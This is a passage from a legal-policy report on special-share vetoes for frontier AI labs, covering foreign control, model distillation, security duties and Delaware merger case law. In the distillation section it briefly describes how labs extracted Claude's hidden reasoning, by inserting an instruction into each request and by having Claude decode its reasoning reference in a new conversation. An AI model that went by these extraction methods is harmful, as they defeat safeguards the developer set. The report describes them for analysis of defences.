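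Rolls-Royce avoided the problem by moving the special share up the ownership chain. The group put a new top company, Rolls-Royce Group, above the original one in 2003, and another, Rolls-Royce Holdings, above that in 2011. Rolls-Royce Group's articles of 2011 provide for a £1 special share in that company, and Rolls-Royce Holdings' articles now do the same. Anyone buying the whole group therefore has to buy shares in the company the veto protects.

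This works when the top company is domestic and agrees to issue the share. A government can't normally force a foreign parent to issue one, and the parent's own government may object to an attempt.

### What the Dutch could do about Nexperia

Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, paid more than 30 billion yuan for it between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech did this largely by buying out the funds above Yuching, the holding company that owned Nexperia's shares, so most of the change happened higher up the ownership chain. The Netherlands had no general law for screening such deals until 2023.

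On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952, after signs that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded its owner Wingtech, was improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* adds that Nexperia and 30 related entities could not change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The order restricted the subsidiary and left Wingtech's ownership unchanged, much as a special share would.

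A court went further the following week, at the request of Nexperia's board members, not the government. It suspended Zhang and moved all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Yuching still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. Yuching kept one share so it could attend meetings and receive shareholder information.

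China responded with export controls on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites, which disrupted supplies to carmakers. The minister suspended his order on November 19, 2025, after talks with Beijing, and called the suspension a constructive step (Dutch government (2025)). The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

By then the company had split in practice. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, including important factories for the final stages of production, and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025. The administrator could outvote Wingtech at a meeting in the Netherlands, but managers in China had stopped taking instructions from head office.

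On November 11, 2026, the Dutch court barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million for violations. Officials appointed by the court are now asking whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny preparing to sell a majority or divide the company. Wingtech says they proposed that it keep Nexperia's Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation.

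### Deals where the buyer and seller are both abroad

China has shown that a state can intervene in a sale well above the business it cares about in the ownership chain. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved to Singapore in June 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that on paper an American company was buying a Singaporean one.

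On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the acquisition of Manus and told the parties to cancel it (CGTN, *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation*, 2026). The agency relied on security review rules in force since 2021, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). *The Manus Decision* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of those rules to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

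Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back. By September, Manus was independent again under its founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*). But Meta had owned Manus for about four months before the order, long enough for Meta's engineers to learn a good deal about how the agent worked.

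Another state probably could not copy this by putting a broad definition in a company's articles. China's notice was a single sentence and did not explain how the deal came under Chinese jurisdiction. Beijing's practical leverage probably mattered more than any definition. Two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China during the review, and Meta earns a lot from Chinese advertisers.

Britain had less success with Imagination Technologies, a designer of graphics chips. Canyon Bridge, an investment firm then based in California, bought Imagination in 2017 for £550 million. Nearly all the money came from China Reform, a Chinese state-owned investor. The British government allowed the deal, reportedly reassured that Canyon Bridge was under American regulation. Canyon Bridge later moved to the Cayman Islands.

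In April 2020, China Reform tried to put four of its representatives on Imagination's board. It backed down after ministers and members of Parliament objected, and Canyon Bridge kept the company. Neither the move to the Cayman Islands nor the attempt to appoint directors required a change in Imagination's shareholders, so a clause triggered only by share purchases would not have covered them. Under the CFIUS definition of control, which includes power that has not been used, China Reform might have counted as controlling Imagination in 2017.

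### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014, and a year later created Alphabet as its own parent company. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its American AI team. Suppose the British government had obtained a special share in DeepMind's UK company, with the sample clause, before the purchase. Limb (1) would have required consent for the purchase, but would have had little effect afterwards, because Google would still have held every vote.

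A hostile foreign takeover of Alphabet is hard to imagine. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Most transfers convert those shares into ordinary ones with one vote each, so if both founders sold their shares, probably no single shareholder would gain control.

The more likely risk for Britain is that Google moves the work to California. Whether a veto would help depends on what the UK company has. Its income has come largely from research for the rest of the group, so the rights to Google's Gemini models may well belong to an American company. Copies of the models also run in data centres around the world. Britain could veto a transfer of code that the UK company owned, or an agreement to release its researchers, but it could not stop Google from training the next Gemini elsewhere.

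The added limbs would also hinder routine transfers. The "group" in limbs (2B) and (2C) excludes the lab's parent, so DeepMind would need consent every time it sent Google a protected model. The government would have to give a standing consent for transfers to Google, which could usefully end if control of Alphabet changed. Google would then keep the copies it already had but get no new ones from DeepMind.

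### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, paying in its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Even if the American government had held a special share in xAI, limb (1) would not have required its consent, because SpaceX is American. Elon Musk also controlled both companies.

But the deal made xAI's outside investors shareholders in its parent, SpaceX. A foreign fund that owned 10% of xAI would have received about 2% of the combined company, since xAI made up a fifth of its value. If the fund then bought more SpaceX shares, xAI's register would not show the purchase. SpaceX could also absorb the lab, leaving no subsidiary for the special share to protect. Limb (2A) requires consent for a transfer of weights up to a parent, but also listing a merger or dissolution of the lab as a trigger would be safer.

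Washington could follow the Rolls-Royce example and seek a share in the top company, SpaceX, an option London lacks with DeepMind. It would have to draft that share narrowly, because a 25% disposal test applied to all of SpaceX would mostly measure rockets and satellites, and could allow the company to dispose of the lab without consent. A foreign state that hosted only an xAI data centre could veto much less, perhaps the sale of the site or the removal of the machines.

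### Counting votes through a chain

"Directly or indirectly" is the usual phrase for including a parent company's owners, but it does not specify how to measure indirect holdings, and three possible methods give very different answers. One multiplies the percentages at each level. Another follows the chain only where someone has a majority at each link above the lab, which is roughly how Britain's National Security and Investment Act treats indirect holdings. A drafter could also apply the Takeover Code's 30% threshold to each of those links.

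| Foreign fund's votes | Multiplying | Majority at each link | 30% at each link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of company A, which has 51% of company B, which has 51% of the lab | 13.3% | 51% | 51% |
| 40% of a parent that owns the whole lab | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of a parent that owns the whole lab | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying gives the worst result in the first row. The fund can outvote everyone at every level, yet it stays below the 15% cap. The majority method misses the 40% holder, who would often get its way at a listed parent where many shareholders don't vote. (The Act also covers some kinds of dominant influence, which might catch it.)

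The 30% method seems the best of the three for a lab. It misses the 20% holder, but that investor probably can't direct the parent. The main worry is what the parent might show the investor, and limb (1A), on access, could deal with that if "investor" included anyone with shares in a company above the lab.

### Rights that take effect in the subsidiary

The lab's articles do not bind the parent's shareholders, who can sell to whomever they like. The clause therefore has to change what happens inside the lab after such a sale:

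> (1B) for limb (1), a person that controls a company also holds all the votes that company holds. A person controls a company if it has 30 per cent of that company's votes, or can appoint or remove half of that company's directors.
>
> If a foreign person reaches the limit in this way without the Special Shareholder's consent, then until the Special Shareholder consents:
>
> (a) an independent trustee casts those votes in the Company;
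>
> (b) a security board, whose members the Special Shareholder has approved, decides who may access protected assets; and
>
> (c) any standing consent to share protected assets with a parent lapses.
>
> If the Company learns of an agreement that would have this effect, it must report the agreement within two business days.

The reporting duty is weaker than it looks, because a subsidiary may be the last to learn of a change in its parent's ownership. A listed parent usually keeps a bid secret until the announcement, but large takeovers normally take months to complete after that, which leaves time for a review. For a private parent, the government should ask for more when it first approves the ownership. It could require every company up the chain to sign a contract to report changes, which it could enforce in addition to the lab's articles.

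Paragraph (a) copies what the Dutch court did with Nexperia's votes. Limb (1A) should still apply to the parent's rights as a shareholder. Otherwise, a parent with a single share could use its right to "information" to obtain training methods.

The security board has an American precedent. When a foreign company owns a defence contractor, the Pentagon can require a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with security clearances run the business with very little involvement from the owner. The owner typically keeps a say over a few matters, including mergers and the sale of substantial assets. A lab's agreement would have to remove the owner's say over sales of protected assets, or the new owner could veto a sale that the government wanted.

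A lab's formal independence may mean little if its parent supplies the money and the chips. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. Even if a security board at DeepMind could refuse to give Google a file, it could not keep the lab's computers running if Google stopped paying for them.

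The most drastic remedy is an option to buy the lab. Few governments could afford a frontier lab at a fair price, so the option should let the government name an approved buyer. The buyer would also need the means to run the lab. A buyer of DeepMind, for example, might get several thousand researchers and a London office, but no right to Gemini and no Google chips. The option is worth having only if the lab keeps a usable copy of its models and a contract for computing power that continues after the sale. Both would be large concessions for a parent company, and some parents would put their next lab in another country instead.

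### When two states claim a veto

Two governments can hold vetoes over the same sale without conflict. If Britain and the United States could each block a sale of DeepMind, the sale would need consent from both, and a refusal by either would leave ownership unchanged. The company could obey both governments, though deals would take longer.

A manager with duties in two countries may have no lawful course when one state orders something that the other forbids. The Dutch court told Wingtech to withdraw claims from a Chinese court and not to enforce a Chinese order against Nexperia. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China and warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The Chinese court had already frozen about 2.1 billion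 yuan of assets.

Paragraphs (a) and (b) of limb (1B) carry this risk because they take powers away from an owner whose own government may order it to use them. A forced sale carries more risk, and paragraph (c) carries the least because it only requires the lab to stop sending files. An exception for acts that foreign law requires would let the parent's government cancel the veto by passing a law. Allied governments would do better to agree in advance which of them decides about which assets.

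Without an agreement, a host state's control depends largely on where the assets are. The Dutch court kept control of Nexperia's votes and European operations, but the factories in China remained under the people running them. A host state that wants a veto over a foreign-owned lab should therefore consider where the weights, keys and computers are, and ask for a working copy of the model within its borders before it approves the parent.

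## Can capability leave with no transaction at all?

A foreign company can acquire some of a lab's capability without buying shares, signing a licence or hiring anyone. It can open ordinary customer accounts, ask the lab's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. It can also steal the weights.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

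A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token it knows a probability, and then picks one. In the simplest kind of distillation, the student reads the teacher's answers, and training raises the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher picked. For one token, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

> loss = −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token

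If the student gave that token a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3. At 50% it is about 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. Training lowers the total loss across all tokens in all the answers.

A lab that distils its own model can also use the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with", and the teacher gives "food" 70%, "water" 20% and "milk" 10%. The loss becomes:

> loss = −(0.7 log *p*(food) + 0.2 log *p*(water) + 0.1 log *p*(milk))

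This is lowest when the student gives the same three probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher picked, perhaps "food", and would have to ask many times to learn that "water" was also a good answer. The student therefore learns less per token from text than from full probabilities, but an outsider can make up some of the difference by collecting more text.

The most useful text is often the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A single hard problem can produce thousands of tokens, and the student can imitate each step. Labs now often hide this reasoning or show customers only a summary.

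### How much does the student learn?

Early results were discouraging for imitators. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they had barely improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning, except on tasks that closely resembled their training examples.

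Training a smaller model on a reasoning model's outputs can give it much of the larger model's ability in mathematics. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored 47%.

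A student model may need very few examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained one on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning from a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, the student's score on the same competition rose from 8 right answers out of 30 to 15. It had presumably already learned most of the mathematics, and the examples trained it to work through a problem at length.

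A newer test used a frontier model as the teacher. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. When trained on summaries instead, it scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning left about 44% more bugs unsolved, but the student could still program well. The two scores do not show how much of that ability came from Claude, because the student could already do some programming before this training.

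Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", meaning that distillation improves some capabilities much more than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the gain also depends on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. A rival with a strong model and plenty of chips therefore gains most. The rival does not learn how the lab trained the teacher model, but it can use that model to help with its own research.

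### What the labs reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

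In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba was five times as high, over a partly overlapping period. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The periods differ, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

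| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

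Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. It also kept at least some of those exchanges for training.

The labs got Claude's hidden reasoning in two ways. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek took the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning, put it into a new conversation, and got Claude to turn it back into the original text.

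Some labs obtained Claude transcripts indirectly. SenseTime bought them from data vendors, which had got them from services that resell access to Claude and record what customers write. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this trade as harder to stop than direct attacks.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a House committee in February. According to The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models, and that people linked to DeepSeek had disguised where their requests came from. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American labs' work (Taipei Times, 2026).

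### Replies and government action

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not replied when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. That article included a response from Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that distillation is common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that does not answer the allegation about fake accounts.

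Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs. It attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

The American government has backed the labs. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in a memo that foreign copiers could release products that seem comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Their advice to American labs, which is not binding, was to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter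 their answers to suspected copiers.

### Why the triggers do not apply

Suppose Alibaba had run its campaign against the sample lab. Limb (1) would not apply because no votes changed hands, nor would limb (2), because the lab still had all its assets. Even if Alibaba had paid a dollar for each of its 151 million exchanges, the lab would have received ordinary revenue equal to about 1% of the $15 billion threshold.

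The added limbs don't cover this case either. Limb (2B) stops the lab from giving anyone a right to train another model on a protected asset, but the lab gave Alibaba no such right. The lab thought it was selling subscriptions to thousands of unconnected customers, so there was no known buyer to investigate, no price to compare with a threshold and no proposal for the board to send to the minister.

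Theft is an even clearer case. A veto cannot stop a thief, because the thief does not need the company's agreement.

### What can the lab do in court?

The simplest claim is for breach of contract. Anthropic bans illicit distillation in its terms of service, and Mahmood testified to Congress in April that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of breaking their terms. But a company that buys transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to those terms. A lab that sues a direct customer has to prove who was behind the false names, and may then struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. Labs mostly close the accounts instead, and the copiers open new ones, with one network running more than 20,000 at once.

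Trade-secret law may help more. American law allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) but forbids getting secrets by misrepresentation. An answer that the lab sends to any paying customer is hardly secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection, especially if the copier used a false identity and a trick to extract it.

In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. An American appeals court held that this could be an improper way to take the database behind the quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A lab could argue that mass questioning of its model is similar. But the bot copied part of a database, whereas a student model does not contain a copy of the teacher's weights.

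Copyright is the weakest of the three. American law protects only works with a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright. If copyright does exist, the lab's terms often give it to the customer. British law has given some protection to computer-generated works, but it is unclear whether the lab or the user would own the copyright. Copyright also protects only the wording of an answer, not the ability to produce it.

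It is also awkward for labs to object to distillation, because they train on other people's text themselves. In June 2025 a federal judge agreed with Anthropic that training Claude on books it had bought was fair use. A distiller could cite that decision, although its case would be weaker if its model competed directly with the teacher.

### Permission to train on outputs

The government can still veto what the lab itself agrees to. Letting a partner train a rival model on the lab's outputs, for example, is the lab's decision, so the lab can ask for the government's consent first.

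Limb (2B) mostly covers this, but it has two gaps. First, it refers to using a "protected asset" to train another model, and a partner that trained on old transcripts could argue that it used only text. Second, it exempts customers on the lab's general terms. If the lab deleted the ban on distillation from those terms, every customer could distil the lab's models without needing consent.

A lab can also give permission after its capability has been copied. It might settle a claim against a distiller by letting the distiller keep the student model for a fee. The veto should cover such a settlement, but not a lab's decision to forgo a claim because a lawsuit would cost too much.

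### Publishing the weights

When a lab publishes its model's weights, it disposes of them to everyone at once. Nobody has to pay, or sign anything beyond a standard licence, and the lab cannot get the copies back. People who download the model can remove its safeguards. They can also see its full output probabilities, which lets them distil it more efficiently than someone who has only its text output.

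Limb (2A) probably already requires consent to publish a model's weights, but publication should have its own rule because the arguments for it differ from those for a sale. Open weights let outside researchers study a model and let small companies run it without depending on the lab.

The American agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI had published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Moonshot did not need fake accounts to distil it.

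A further limb could deal with both kinds of decision:

> (2E) neither the Company nor any company it controls may:
>
> (a) publish a protected asset, unless the public can already lawfully download a model that is at least as capable; or
>
> (b) permit anyone outside the group to train a general-purpose AI model on the outputs of a protected asset, whether by contract, by changing its general terms, by supplying records of outputs or by settling a claim.
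>
> Publication that paragraph (a) allows does not need consent under limbs (2A) or (2B).

The term "general-purpose" leaves ordinary customers free to train small models on outputs, for example to sort their email. Under the exception in paragraph (a), a foreign lab that publishes a strong model can end the veto over the release of similar ones. That seems right, because by then a refusal would protect very little. The independent evaluator suggested for limb (2A) could settle disputes about which model is more capable by testing them in the areas that worry the government most.

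As with a sale of weights, treating silence as consent would be risky. An American government that refused consent might face a free-speech challenge. Courts have treated some source code as protected speech, but they have not settled whether model weights count.

### A duty to keep the model secure

To guard against covert copying and theft, the government needs a promise about how the lab protects its models. This could be written as a veto. Under its charter, U.S. Steel needs consent to reduce the investments it has promised, and a lab could likewise need consent to weaken its security. But the lab needs a continuing duty to keep its security up to date, because attackers improve. If it kept the same defences for three years, it would become less secure without weakening anything.

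The duty should name the attackers that the lab must be able to resist. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the think tank RAND, describes five levels of security. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 to stop the most important operations of the most capable states. A private lab probably cannot reach level 5 without government help, so a clause that required it immediately would put the lab in breach.

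Insiders need particular attention. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors said he pasted material into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. He took documents rather than model weights, but a lab that monitored only for very large files would have missed the theft.

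The sample clause lists acts that need consent, so a duty needs a separate clause:

> The Company must maintain security measures designed to:
>
> (a) prevent the attackers named in the Schedule, including its own staff and its hosts' staff, from copying a protected asset; and
>
> (b) detect and stop large-scale collection of a protected asset's outputs or hidden reasoning to train a general-purpose AI model.
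>
> The Company and the Special Shareholder must agree the measures each year. If they cannot agree, an independent expert decides, and the existing measures continue until then.
>
> A theft or a copying campaign is not a breach if the Company kept to the agreed measures. Limb (3) also protects this clause.

The last paragraph matters because no lab can stop every attack. If every theft counted as a breach, the lab would have a reason not to look for thefts.

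The articles should not list the specific measures, because these change too quickly. Anthropic now stops new customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to expose Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that look like extraction, and requires some suspicious users to prove their identity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

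These defences seem to work, but perhaps not well enough. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that they cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A 99% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models in 2025. The comparison is rough, because many exchanges make poor training examples. But Anthropic has also found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

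A stricter duty would harm some honest customers. Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. The American agencies recommend secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers. That could harm a misidentified customer more than blocking would, because the customer might rely on a bad answer without knowing that the lab had made it worse.

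According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning distillers away, and pointed out that ignoring distillers is easier because they are paying customers. This is a good argument for a binding duty, since a lab under financial pressure might otherwise tolerate them.

But a duty on one lab can send copiers to another. Zhipu wanted to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. It turned instead to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, which it thought were less protected. A government with a special share in only one lab could therefore do little about distillation across the industry. A law setting the same security standard for every frontier lab would work better, and the special share could then add any requirements specific to its own lab's models.

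## How do courts read a veto clause that does not quite fit the deal?

A court reads a company's articles, including the rights attached to a special share, much as it reads a commercial contract. If the company disputes the veto, the judge interprets the wording rather than deciding what would best protect national security.

Suppose the sample lab is a Delaware company and its directors want to escape the veto. They set up a wholly owned shell company, Newlab, whose charter has no special share, and merge the lab into it. Each ordinary share becomes a Newlab share, the special share becomes $1 in cash, and Newlab owns the weights and all the lab's other assets. Under limb (3), no change to the sample clause takes effect without consent. The directors could argue that they have not changed the clause, because the company it bound no longer exists.

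### The Delaware merger cases

Delaware judges have dealt with similar manoeuvres in disputes over preferred stock. Preferred stockholders get special rights, such as a first claim on dividends, and often a vote on changes to those rights. The rights must be clear from the charter, because courts will not presume them. A judge would probably apply the same rule to a government's special share.

In 1989 Time was buying Warner Communications in two steps. It had already paid cash for about half of Warner's ordinary shares, and planned to get the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would also convert BHC's preferred stock in Warner into preferred stock in Time. Warner's charter gave BHC a vote on any step that would "alter or change" the preferred stock's rights for the worse, and on any charter amendment that would harm it. Both sides assumed for the case that the exchange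 would harm BHC.

Allen still held in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989) that BHC had no vote. The merger harmed BHC by converting its shares, and Warner would amend the charter only to tidy up afterwards. The words "alter or change" closely matched the section of Delaware's company statute that gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter amendments. A different section governs mergers and gives no such vote. The drafters had also given BHC a vote on certain mergers elsewhere in the charter, so they evidently knew how to write one.

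Allen relied on the doctrine of independent legal significance. A company that follows the statutory procedure for a merger does not also have to meet the requirements for an amendment, even if the result is the same. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, quoted his description of this as a "bedrock doctrine" in a 2026 decision, according to Go Syfert's database entry *Warner Commun. v. Chris-craft Indus*.

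In April 1998, Avatex, a financially troubled company, tried something close to the Newlab manoeuvre. It created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. The preferred shareholders would get about 73% of Xetava's common stock but lose their special rights. Avatex's charter required the holders of two-thirds of one series of preferred stock to approve any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

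Those last six words decided the case. The lower court had followed *Warner*, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed it in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998). In a consolidation, every existing company disappears into a new one, so there is no surviving charter to amend. If the clause covered only amendments to a surviving charter, as Avatex argued, the word "consolidation" would have no effect. The clause therefore had to cover deals in which Avatex disappeared, and wiping out its charter counted as a repeal.

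The six words do not give a vote on every merger. The Avatex shareholders accepted that they would have had no vote if the merger had given them cash, or the same kind of stock in the new company. This could be a serious gap for a government, because a special share usually has a nominal value of £1 or $1. A lab could pay that amount and argue that it had simply cashed the government out. Another series of Avatex preferred stock had the safer right to approve almost any merger, but none of that series was outstanding.

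Juniper Financial, a credit-card company, needed $50 million in 2002, and only its controlling shareholder, the Canadian bank CIBC, would provide it. The venture-capital firm Benchmark held preferred stock issued earlier. Holders of that stock had a class vote on harmful changes to their rights, and another before Juniper could "authorize or issue" stock ranking above theirs. Juniper considered amending its charter, realised that these holders might block the change, and arranged to merge a shell subsidiary into itself instead. The whole financing would cut their stake from about 29% to 7%, and the merger would cut their claim in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

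Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, refused to stop the deal. He called Benchmark's argument about authorising new stock "appealing and rational", but Juniper's charter lacked the words that had won the Avatex case, and its drafters wrote it after that decision. A vaguer phrase might not have helped either. Noble cited an earlier case in which the court held that a charter covering changes made by amendment "or otherwise" did not cover a merger.

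Benchmark did slightly better on the new stock, because Juniper would issue it after the merger, under a separate contract, so the vote on issuing stock did apply. But CIBC had a right to waive that vote, and Noble thought it could probably use that right. He also weighed the harm an injunction would do. Juniper expected to fall below its regulators' capital standard within about two weeks, and in a liquidation Benchmark would probably have received nothing. A government that tried to block a struggling lab's rescue could face the same argument.

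### The opening words of the U.S. Steel charter

The drafters of U.S. Steel's 2025 charter seem to have learned from these cases. In the text that Techdirt reproduces, the company needs consent for the listed acts whether it does them "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". Similar words in Avatex's charter applied only to changes in the charter, but U.S. Steel's come before the whole list, so they also apply to selling a steelworks or moving the headquarters.

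Putting the words there also avoids weakening limbs (1) and (3), which could happen if the lab's drafter added the words to limb (2) alone. In both *Warner* and *Benchmark*, the judge treated a mention of mergers in one provision as a sign that the drafters had not meant to cover them in another.

The opening words cover more ways of doing a listed act, but they do not add acts to the list. For example, the list does not mention patents, so U.S. Steel does not need consent merely because it sells some, whether by contract or by merger.

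### When the owner changes but the asset stays put

Roche, the Swiss drug and diagnostics group, bought BioVeris in 2007 for about $600 million. BioVeris had lost $27.9 million the year before on revenue of $20.6 million, but it owned patents on a technique for testing blood and other samples. Roche wanted only the intellectual property, which it valued at about $1.4 billion. Within months it had closed BioVeris's research plant and told every employee when their job would end.

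Two companies known together as Meso had rights connected with the same technology. They had signed an agreement that barred anyone from assigning certain rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without their consent. Roche did not ask for their consent and instead used a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer's shell company merges into the target and ceases to exist. The target becomes the buyer's subsidiary and keeps everything it owned.

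Meso argued that the deal was in substance a transfer of the patents to Roche. Parsons (2013), in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*, held that BioVeris had assigned nothing, because it owned the patents before and after the merger. He relied on the doctrine of independent legal significance, as Allen had. Meso also cited a California federal court decision that had treated such a merger as an assignment, but Parsons ruled for Roche on this point.

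The result might have been different if BioVeris had merged into a Roche company and ceased to exist. Delaware courts have generally accepted that in such a merger the company's property passes to the survivor by operation of law. But in an earlier partnership case, the court would not assume that a ban on transfers covered a merger that did the other partners no real harm.

If a foreign buyer used a reverse triangular merger to take over the sample lab itself, limb (1) would require consent, because the buyer would end up with all the votes. The danger is a merger with one of the lab's subsidiaries. Suppose the lab keeps $20 billion of computers, a third of its net assets, in a subsidiary, and a buyer's shell merges into that subsidiary. The subsidiary still owns the computers, while the lab's shares in it turn into cash. The government could call this a disposal under limb (2), but the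 lab could cite *Meso Scale* to argue that nobody had transferred the computers. Limb (2A) already prevents this for model weights.

### What an English court might add

English courts, and courts in countries that follow English law, sometimes read an unwritten term into a company's articles. The best-known modern case involves a special share. When Belize privatised its telephone company, the government kept a special share with a nominal value of one Belize dollar. Its holder could appoint two of the eight directors. A holder that also owned ordinary shares amounting to 37.5% of the company's capital could appoint two more, and nobody else could remove those two.

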